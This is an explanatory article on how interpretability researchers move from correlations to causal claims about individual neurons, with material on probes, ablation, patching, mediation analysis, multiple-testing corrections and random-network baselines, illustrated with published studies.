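# Correlation and causation in the study of individual neurons in neural networks

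## What does it mean to say that a neuron causes a behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through many small numerical steps. A training algorithm shapes these steps by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one step affects the next. It adjusts them gradually over many examples until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the steps by hand, even the makers of a network that works very well cannot simply read how it works from its weights. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out, often by studying small pieces of a network and working out what each one does.

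Researchers usually find a correlation first. They notice that part of the network becomes active whenever the input has a certain property, or that the part forms during training at about the time the network gains some skill. The part is sometimes responsible for the behaviour, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this. To check, researchers change the part in a trained network and watch the output, or they train the whole network again with one thing altered.

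### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Each neuron in a layer computes one number in the output list, called the neuron's activation for the given input. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The activation of neuron *i* is *a*ᵢ = σ(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ), where *x* is the incoming list, *w*ᵢ holds the neuron's weights, *b*ᵢ is the constant and σ is the nonlinear function.

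Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of component add their results to these lists. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each position on its own.

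In a transformer, "neuron" usually means one of the hidden numbers inside an MLP layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that these numbers are singled out because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives the individual coordinates a distinct place in the computation. In the running list (the residual stream), the coordinates are no more special than any other direction. Usage varies, though, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls any entry of any layer's output a neuron. "Unit" is a convenient word for neurons, channels and attention heads.

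A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Running the same code on the same data with a different seed produces a different network, and neuron 212 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 212 in the other.

Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and one of its neurons has a high activation on positive reviews and stays near zero on negative ones. The neuron has high selectivity, meaning that it responds much more strongly to one class of input than to the other. A researcher might also train a probe, a simple separate classifier that takes the network's activations and predicts a label from them. If the probe correctly predicts the tone of 92% of new reviews, the activations contain information about tone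 that a simple classifier can extract, but the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but it would be odd to conclude that the pond represents the word.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

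The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a three-rung hierarchy. *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this hierarchy to the study of network internals. Its main rule is that evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on the next.

Association is the lowest rung. If *h* is the activation of the review neuron and *y* is the verdict, then p(*y* | *h*) is the probability of a verdict among reviews on which the neuron has the value *h*. (A trained network that does no random sampling always gives the same output for the same input, so the probability comes from the choice of review.) To estimate this probability, a researcher only has to run the network and record *h* and *y*. If p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*), the neuron's activation helps predict the verdict. This does not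 show that the neuron computes the tone of the review, or that the network uses it.

The second rung is intervention, written p(*y* | do(*h*)). The "do" means that the experimenter sets the neuron to a value, regardless of the review, and lets the rest of the network run as before. This probability can differ from p(*y* | *h*). Suppose half the reviews are positive, and an earlier neuron *z* is 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones. Both *h* and the verdict copy *z*, and nothing later in the network reads *h*. Then p(*y* = positive | *h* = 1) is 1, because *h* is on only when *z* is on. But p(*y* = positive | do(*h* = 1)) is one half, because the verdict still follows *z* when *h* is forced on. *z* is a confounder, a third factor that causes both *h* and the verdict. In a second network, where *h* still copies *z* but the verdict depends only on *h*, both probabilities are 1. Recordings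 of *h* and *y* would look the same in both networks, so an intervention is needed to distinguish them.

A successful intervention justifies a statement such as "setting this neuron to zero lowers the share of positive verdicts by a given amount on reviews like these". Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not show that the neuron is *the* mechanism behind the verdict, since other routes to it may exist. They also stress that the effect may differ on untested kinds of input, such as sarcastic reviews or restaurant reviews.

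Questions on the third rung concern a particular case, such as whether the network would still have judged this review positive if the neuron had been silent. Pearl's method for answering such counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction uses everything observed about the case to infer the background conditions that produced it. Action changes the variable of interest. Prediction then runs the system forward with those background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching, a common experiment that replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on a second input, performs only the action step. The other two steps require a structural model, which states explicitly which variables depend on which and what stays fixed.

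This looks too strict for the simplest cases. At the level of its arithmetic, a trained network is a structural model, and Mueller and colleagues treat its computation graph as a complete causal graph from input to output. Anyone can rerun the same review with the neuron set to zero and everything before it unchanged, and the result exactly answers the question about that neuron and that review. Questions about concepts are harder, such as "Would the verdict have changed if the network had not registered the praise?" Nobody knows which activations together amount to registering the praise, so nobody knows what to set. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and true counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open problem.

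Much of the confusion goes away once a researcher names the estimand, the precise quantity that would answer the question. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from data. For the review neuron, p(*y* | *h*) is one estimand and p(*y* | do(*h* = 0)) is another, and even a very accurate estimate of the first may not help with the second. An estimand is identifiable when the available evidence rules out all but one value for it. In the example with *z*, a researcher can't identify the effect of the intervention from recordings of *h* and *y* alone, however many reviews they collect.

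In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi and colleagues found that the language of 53.5% could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. In 12.4% the gap was two rungs, typically where a paper described a probing result with a verb such as "encodes". Language models did most of the classification, with moderate agreement among them, and human-supervised fact-checking covered only 12 of the papers. The scheme also counts "encodes" and "represents" as third-rung words, though many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean "can be decoded from". When Joshi and colleagues set aside the cases that rested only on such conventions, the 53.5% share fell to 47%. The count therefore measures how easily a reader could be misled, not how many of the findings are wrong.

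### Mediators, necessity and sufficiency

Two philosophical accounts of causation underlie the notation. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that an event *E* depends causally on an event *C* if *E* would have happened had *C* happened, and would not have happened had *C* not happened. On James Woodward's more recent account, which Millière and Buckner adopt, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of *Y*'s values, with every other variable held fixed.

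Almost any neuron with outgoing weights will slightly change some output of a neural network if someone changes the neuron's activation enough. Saying that a neuron causes a behaviour in this minimal sense therefore tells us little. It is more informative to say how large the effect is, on which inputs it occurs, and what it is being compared with.

Causal mediation analysis gives a way to put numbers on this. A mediator is a variable that lies on the path from a cause to its effect, as the review neuron may lie between the text and the verdict. Mueller and colleagues organise the whole field around the choice of mediator, which can be a neuron, an attention head, a full layer, or a combination of neurons. Its importance is its indirect effect:

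IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *m* is a measure of the output, *z* is now any mediator, *z*₁ is the value it takes naturally on that input, and *z*₂ is the value the experimenter replaces it with. Suppose the network gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.65 when the neuron is set to zero. The indirect effect is then 0.25. If the experimenter had used the neuron's average activation as the replacement, the second probability might have been 0.80 and the effect only 0.10. Both results are correct, but they estimate different quantities, so a report of "the effect of the neuron" is incomplete unless it states *z*₂.

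The literature often uses two stronger terms, "necessary" and "sufficient". Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither property implies the other. For example, two neurons that both detect praise are each sufficient but not necessary if either one is enough to produce a positive verdict, and each necessary but not sufficient if the verdict requires both. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, meaning a connected group of components that jointly produce a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

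The two groups disagree about what it takes to show necessity. Barez and colleagues test for it by ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or some other reference value. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third rung, because it is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose that ablating the review neuron lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%. The neuron matters on average, but the network still judges most reviews correctly without it. The neuron was therefore not necessary for most reviews, and the average does not show which ones.

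Saying that a neuron represents a feature is an even stronger claim than saying that it causes a behaviour. Millière and Buckner give three conditions from mainstream philosophical theories: the activation must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe provides evidence only for the first. To test the third, one might look for a sarcastic rave that activates the review neuron and leads the network to the wrong verdict.

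### A role in the finished network and a role in learning

The discussion so far has treated the network's weights as fixed. But people who say that a neuron matters often mean, or come to mean, something about how the network acquired its ability. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher then at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, separates the two in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). A researcher may find a neuron that is active when a model is about to produce French, and may even show that raising its activation makes the model produce more French. Saphra argues that this helps explain how the model works but does not settle why it works that way. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a paper on the study of training, similarly distinguishes why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from why it developed the behaviour.

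In the terms introduced above, these are two estimands. For the review network they could be written as follows:

- Role in the finished network: the average over reviews *x* of *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* | do(*h* = 0)), with the trained weights held fixed.
- Role in learning: the average over seeds *s* of *A*(*s*) − *A*(*s* | do(no such neuron forms)), where *A*(*s*) is the accuracy that the network reaches at the end of a training run with seed *s*.

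The first compares two runs of one network on the same review, while the second compares two entire training runs. The two values have no necessary mathematical relationship, and it is easy to describe cases where only one is large.

Suppose a trained network's output depends almost entirely on the review neuron, so that silencing the neuron ruins the network's accuracy. Researchers could then retrain the network from the same starting weights, with a constraint that prevents any single neuron from responding so selectively. The new network may spread the same information over a few hundred neurons and be just as accurate. The selective neuron was therefore essential to the original network, even though the ability could develop without it. In the interview, Saphra points to image classifiers that improved when researchers kept highly selective neurons from forming during training.

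Conversely, a neuron could matter during training but not in the finished network. Early in training, it might respond only to words such as "excellent" and "dull". Later layers could build on that crude signal while they learn to handle negation and irony, but no longer use it by the end of training. Ablating the neuron in the finished network would then have no effect, although without it the network might have learned more slowly or reached a worse solution.

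Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, uses evolution as an analogy for how structures arise in a trained network. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Others may have been needed earlier so that something else could develop, as light sensing had to come before the complex eye. Still others may be side effects that never did anything. The analogy suggests hypotheses but is not evidence for any of them in a particular network, and Saphra insists that causal claims require interventions. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that a network's internal arrangement changes during training. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm change while the algorithm persists, and conclude that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another.

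### Why full access does not settle the matter

On the face of it, a neural network is an ideal subject for causal research. Neuroscientists have to intervene in a brain with drugs, gene knockouts or light-sensitive proteins, and they can observe only a small part of the effects. A researcher with a copy of a network can read every activation, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input as often as needed with nothing else changed.

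Second-rung evidence is therefore easy to get, but it doesn't establish what the neuron responds to. Suppose praise always comes with exclamation marks in the test reviews. The review neuron could be responding to either one, and setting it to zero would change the verdict in both cases. The experiment shows that the neuron matters, but not whether it has anything to do with praise. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. To separate praise from punctuation, a researcher needs reviews in which one varies without the other, and access to the activations doesn't provide them.

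An effect may also arise in a different way than the researcher assumed. Saphra, in Quanta Magazine, again uses the example of the French neuron. Shutting it off may ruin the model's French simply because the neuron interacts strongly with much of the rest of the network, in which case the damage is weak evidence that the neuron has a role specific to French.

A researcher with full access to a finished network can easily copy its weights and replay an input, but the weights contain no record of the states the network passed through during training. Studying those states requires saved checkpoints, and answering causal questions about learning also requires further training runs. Barez and colleagues describe the basic design, the forked run, which starts two or more continuations from one checkpoint and varies a single factor between them. Outsiders can rarely do even observational studies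 of how large commercial models learn. Saphra notes that companies that give some access to the internals seldom release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run is rarer still.

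## Why is a correlation between a neuron and a behaviour weak evidence?

A large network has many thousands of neurons, and some of them will correlate with almost any property of the input. A neuron may carry information that the network does not use, or a confounder may drive both the neuron and the behaviour. The correlation may also appear only in the chosen test examples, or arise by chance because the researcher searched through so many neurons. Researchers have documented all of these cases, and have found convincing correlations in untrained networks.

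### Information that a network does not use

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether image classifiers rely on the units that are most informative for probes. They used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a class such as "bookcase", they measured each unit's selectivity (its average activation on bookcases minus its average on other images) and its magnitude (its average activation on all images). They then divided the units of each layer into sixteen equal groups by these two measures. For each group, they trained a probe to recognise the class. Separately, they set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct label fell in the network's ranking of labels.

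Probes did well on units that respond strongly to the class and on units that respond more to everything else, because low activity in a unit can also help identify a class. Yet ablating the units that were less active for the class had no effect on the network's ability to recognise it. Ablating units that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, though the drop for the junco, a small bird, never exceeded 60. Other groups also mattered in two of the four networks, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

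Part of this result follows from the method. A unit that is almost inactive on pictures of bookcases barely changes when a researcher sets it to zero, so ablating it could hardly have affected the network's output on those pictures. The unit might still help the network avoid labelling other things as bookcases.

A different experiment avoids this problem by swapping activations between images. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple pictures, which it did perfectly. A vision transformer uses patches of the picture as its tokens and reads its answer from an extra summary token. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy. But patching in those activations from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the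 middle layers, where probes read the count much less accurately, the same patching could change the answer from 1 to 2 or back. By the final layers the summary token has apparently already received what it needs, and the patches keep information that nothing later reads. (These results are about whole patch representations, not single neurons.)

A cause can be hard to decode. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme example in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. One direction in the model's activations had a far larger effect under intervention than 100 random directions of the same length. But a probe that used only this direction distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with just 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5% because the two kinds of problem use such different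 words.

*Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) explains why decoders can miss causes. Suppose that *X*₂ causes *X*₁, which causes the response *R*. Once a decoder has *X*₁, *X*₂ adds no information about *R*, so the decoder can ignore *X*₂ even though it is a cause of *R*. A low probe weight is therefore no better evidence against a causal role than a high weight is for one.

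### Confounders inside the network

Layer depth is an easily overlooked confounder. Hayne and colleagues found that both probe accuracy and ablation damage tend to increase with depth. Someone who pooled units from every layer could therefore find that more decodable units are more important, even if decodability and importance were unrelated within each layer.

Activation size can mislead in a similar way. If one unit's activations are all ten times as large as another's, its selectivity, measured as a difference between averages, is also ten times as large, and ablating the unit by setting it to zero is a bigger change. Selectivity and ablation damage may then correlate only because both depend on scale. Hayne and colleagues reduced both problems by comparing units of similar magnitude within the same layer.

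Properties of the text can also be confounders. Suppose a neuron responds to rare words, and the model predicts badly after rare words. The neuron will be active when the model makes mistakes, and a researcher might take it for an "uncertainty neuron" even though word frequency explains the whole correlation.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measured how much such factors matter for real neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Wilam wanted to find the neurons that respond to Python constructs such as the "for" loop. A neuron's activation at the word "for" may reflect the loop, the word itself, its position or the code around it. Wilam therefore subtracted the neuron's average activation on prompts that contain the same word in another role, such as in a comment. He or she then divided the result by the usual spread of the neuron's activations at that kind of position,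 and kept the 5% of neurons with the largest values.

The neurons for "for" as a loop and "for" in a list comprehension overlapped by only about a quarter, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The tokeniser also treats indented and unindented "for" as different tokens, and the neurons for these two overlapped by about half, although both introduce the same kind of loop. So some neurons that appear to respond to loops in general respond to one way of writing them. Even with the controls, changing the mix of surrounding code typically changed the results 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix.

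### Patterns that belong to the dataset

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling objects out of bags and pockets. Each corpus alone suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

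Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets had been chosen for high activation. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But across four corpora, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in the same layer, which no one would expect to have a special meaning, produced patterns 82% of the time.

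Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places sentences with similar meanings near each other, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's running list of numbers, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so it is less surprising that they look no more meaningful than random directions. The advice to test an interpretation on several datasets applies to both kinds of neuron.

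### The best of ten thousand neurons

A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real relationship. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for correlation with a behaviour, and none of them is related to it. If the researcher keeps every neuron with p below 0.01, they will keep 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 neurons on average, all of them false positives.

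Suppose a researcher measures how 10,000 neurons correlate with a behaviour across 100 film reviews. Even if none of the neurons is related to the behaviour, and they vary independently, the strongest correlation will typically be nearly 0.4 in size by chance. On 100 new reviews, the same neuron's correlation will usually be within 0.2 of zero. The simplest protection is therefore to choose the neuron on one set of inputs and test it on another.

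The researcher can also lower the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001. The expected number of false discoveries is then 0.01, so the chance of making even one is at most 1%. But real relationships become harder to detect. A correlation of 0.2 across 400 reviews has a p-value of about 0.00006, which passes the original threshold but fails the corrected one. With 600 reviews, the same correlation would pass both.

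The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* results. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below *q*. With *q* = 0.05, a list of 300 neurons would contain, on average, at most about 15 false ones. That is often acceptable when the researcher will test the candidates again.

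Even when a network has far more selective units than chance would produce, the interpretation can be doubtful. Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained units that respond to the number of dots in an image. They showed it 336 images and found 3,601 such units among the 37,632 in its last convolutional layer, or 9.6%. At their threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would give about 376. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and found that 12.8% of the units were selective, so the selectivity did not require learning to recognise objects.

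Zhang and Wu also found that the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per condition and to zero with 80, which they took as proof that these units were never real. This drop is weaker evidence against the original claim than the result from the untrained network, because the definition required that a unit show *no* significant response to the style of the dots. With enough images, even a tiny response to style becomes significant and disqualifies a unit that does respond to number.

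### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of places tested, found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and some deeper ones. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find.

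Even in a randomly initialised BERT, when it is given 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlate with the tone of the review at p < 0.05, and a probe predicts the tone better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the weak individual correlations. The harder cases are results that are much better than chance but no better than those the same method finds in a random network.

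The paper therefore proposes a different comparison. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as probe accuracy. The researcher then randomises the weights *B* times, applies the same method each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100. The test doesn't require retraining the model being studied, so it takes fairly little compute.

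*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on three probing results, each with 100 random networks:

- For the tone of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did better than the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, in a small language model called Pythia-160m, the final layers clearly did better. Much of the geographical information was already present in the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts with for each token.

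However, even a random network's activations carry information about its input. Different words in a review produce different activations, so a probe can learn that certain activations go with "excellent". If a probe does no better on a trained layer than on random networks, its accuracy is no evidence that training put information about tone there, but the layer may still contain that information and even use it. A layer on which the probe does better has gained something from training, though the rest of the network may not use it.

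The paper calls this kind of correction a low bar. Its main concern is identifiability, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well. It recommends that researchers state the quantity they want to estimate, report their uncertainty, and say which alternative explanations remain. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### Descriptions of neurons in words

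A popular way to study many neurons is to have a language model describe each one. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to guess the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, and they scored the description by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. In an observational test on new sentences, the neuron was active 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fitted the description. When the neuron was active, the text fitted the description only 50% of the time. A high score can hide such errors because it depends on few examples. If a neuron responds to "2000"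 but not "2001", a description that names both years can get a perfect score, since "2001" will rarely appear in five random pieces of text.

For the interventional test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that depend on a concept, such as continuing "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for 2000 should make the model answer 2001. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen neurons on most tasks, with an exception for numbers. Neurons chosen directly by how well their activation correlated with the concept did much better. But no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, and the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons.

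Later scoring methods need less computation. In one common method, described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a language model uses the description to predict which new pieces of text will activate the unit, and the score is the share of correct predictions. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 100 random neurons from an ordinary transformer scored 0.565 on a test of this kind, where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons from a transformer that allows only a few neurons to be active at once scored 0.866. The sparse design makes neurons easier to describe. But the score measures only how well a description predicts activation, so Joshi and colleagues classify it as associational evidence.

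Features of an untrained network can also get high interpretability scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. In many settings, the features of a random transformer scored about as well as those of a trained one, especially for larger models. Features from random transformers tended to respond to a single token, which is easy to describe, while the later layers of trained models had features that responded to a wider range of tokens.

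In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. An intervention can therefore succeed without showing that the researcher has found the model's own features. These versions were only partly random, though, since the rest of each autoencoder could still learn.

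### Are the most selective features the most important?

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) followed a set of features through five stages: designing the test, extracting features, intervening on them, checking them on new kinds of input, and using them as monitors. The task was for GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An autoencoder found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the correct answer. These features are combinations of activations, not neurons, but researchers commonly select both in the same way.

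Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for the matching name and barely changed its preference for other names. But even with fifteen of the features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

Munigety compared the selectivity of the top ten features with the effect of removing them, and found a correlation of −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was the other person, and removing it reduced preference by 0.34 units. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active when Jane was the answer, but removing it reduced preference by 1.16 units.

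This result is a good reason not to rank features by selectivity alone, but it is weak evidence that more selective features are generally less important. With ten features, a correlation of −0.56 has a p-value of about 0.09, and without Sid and Eve, the two most selective features, the correlation shrinks to about −0.24. According to the study's text, the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but its figures show a smaller effect for Dan, the least selective of the ten, than for Adam. Since all ten features were chosen for being selective, the comparison cannot show whether selective features matter more than unselective ones.

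### Counting training runs

Counting each neuron as a separate data point can overstate the evidence about learning. Suppose a researcher trains eight networks with different seeds, each with 10,000 neurons, and asks whether networks with more selective neurons become more accurate. The researcher has 80,000 measurements of selectivity but only eight of accuracy, so the correlation has a sample size of eight.

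Neurons from the same run are not independent for this purpose, because they share a seed and everything else that was particular to the run. If average selectivity varies between runs with variance τ², and neurons vary within a run with variance σ², then the average over *R* runs of *N* neurons has variance

τ²/*R* + σ²/(*RN*)

Adding neurons reduces only the second term. It makes each network's average more precise but gives no information about how other runs would have turned out.

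With eight runs, a correlation between selectivity and accuracy must exceed about 0.71 in size to reach p below 0.05. If the researcher gave each neuron its network's accuracy and treated all 80,000 neurons as independent, a correlation of 0.01 would appear significant. Saving 100 checkpoints from each run doesn't solve the problem, because checkpoints from the same run share its history and so aren't independent either. If the runs also differ in some setting, such as the learning rate, that setting may affect both selectivity and accuracy, however many runs there are.

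### What correlations are good for

Correlations are a quick way to find candidate neurons, because one pass over a dataset is enough to record every neuron, whereas testing each one by intervention takes many passes. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the 20% of first-layer neurons that correlated best with a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's causal effect. Wilam found that, for 14 of 16 Python constructs, ablating the selected neurons at the end of pretraining damaged the model's predictions more than ablating random ones. Many of these neurons respond to several constructs, so some of the damage may be general.

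A correlation can also be enough when the goal is to predict behaviour, not intervene on it. A monitor that warns of likely errors only needs a signal that reliably accompanies them, whether or not it causes them. Munigety rephrased the test sentences and found that removing a feature now had less than half its original effect, on average. Yet the same features still perfectly separated the test cases by which name the model was about to give. They were less useful for eight new names outside the autoencoder's training data. Other features responded most strongly to those names, so a monitor built on the original ten would have tracked the wrong features.

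## What can be learned by changing neurons in a trained network?

To test whether a neuron matters, a researcher can change its activation while the trained network is running and see how the output changes. The size of the effect depends on the replacement value, as the review neuron showed. The same neurons can look important with one value and irrelevant with another.

### Four ways to replace an activation

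In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher has to choose which tokens to intervene at as well as what value to give the activation. Researchers often choose the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer.

Imagine a neuron in the film-review network whose activation averages 2.5 and is 2.7 on the review being tested.

- Zero ablation writes in 0. It tests what happens when the neuron contributes nothing at all.
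- Mean ablation writes in the neuron's average over a reference set of reviews, 2.5. It tests whether it matters that the activation is higher than usual on this review.
- Resampling writes in the activation from another review, perhaps 2.4. It tests whether the output depends on anything the neuron registers about this particular review. Whatever the two reviews have in common, such as being in English, stays in place.
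- Patching writes in the activation from a second input that the researcher picked for a reason, such as the same review with "excellent" changed to "dreadful". It tests whether the effect of that change passes through the neuron.

Names for these interventions vary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for replacing an activation with its value on a deliberately altered input, which others call patching. It also lists optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

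A neuron's activation can be split into two parts, *a*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*), where μ is the average and δ(*x*) is the deviation on input *x*. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*). Zero ablation changes the review neuron's activation by 2.7, while mean ablation changes it by 0.2. Later layers may have come to depend on the constant part, 2.5, so zero isn't a neutral value for this neuron.

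Whether a unit is set to zero or to its average makes little difference if that average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that respond to grammar. In five language models whose units average almost exactly zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

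### Measuring the effect

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Many experiments measure the margin *m*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. With the margin as the measure, the earlier formula for the effect of one mediator extends to a set of neurons *S*:

Δ(*S*) = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* | do(*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for every *i* in *S*))

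where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ is its replacement value. If the margin falls from 4 to 3, the effect is 1, or 25% of the original margin. If the effect is larger than the original margin, the model now prefers the alternative.

Probabilities and accuracy can hide effects that the margin reveals. With only two possible answers, a drop in the margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability of the correct one from 99.97% to 98.2% and leaves accuracy unchanged. But a large change in the margin may make no practical difference, so it helps to also report whether the answer changed.

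A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has too many to test one at a time. Researchers often use attribution patching to narrow them down. It estimates each neuron's effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation changes:

Δᵢ ≈ (*a*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ) × ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵢ

The training software can compute this for every neuron at once. But the formula assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from *a*ᵢ to *v*ᵢ, so the top candidates still need to be tested with a real intervention. The rankings can also be unstable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a gradient score to rank neurons in Google's Gemma 4 models on texts where the model gets stuck repeating itself. For different outputs from the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 20%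 in another.

### Direct and indirect effects

Δ(*S*) includes the effects of the change through every route. Researchers can block one of these routes to find out how a neuron acts. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* for some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons have large outgoing weights, which usually suggests that they are important, but the weights barely favour any token over any other.

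After the last layer, GPT-2 Small has a running list of 768 numbers. A step called LayerNorm subtracts the list's average and divides by its standard deviation. The unembedding matrix then turns the list into 50,257 logits, one for each token. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the neurons affect the logits through this division. When one is active, it adds a large amount to the list, almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly erases. The standard deviation rises, LayerNorm shrinks the rest of the list, and the logits move closer together. If the only two plausible tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits lowers that to 73%, so the model makes the same prediction with less confidence.

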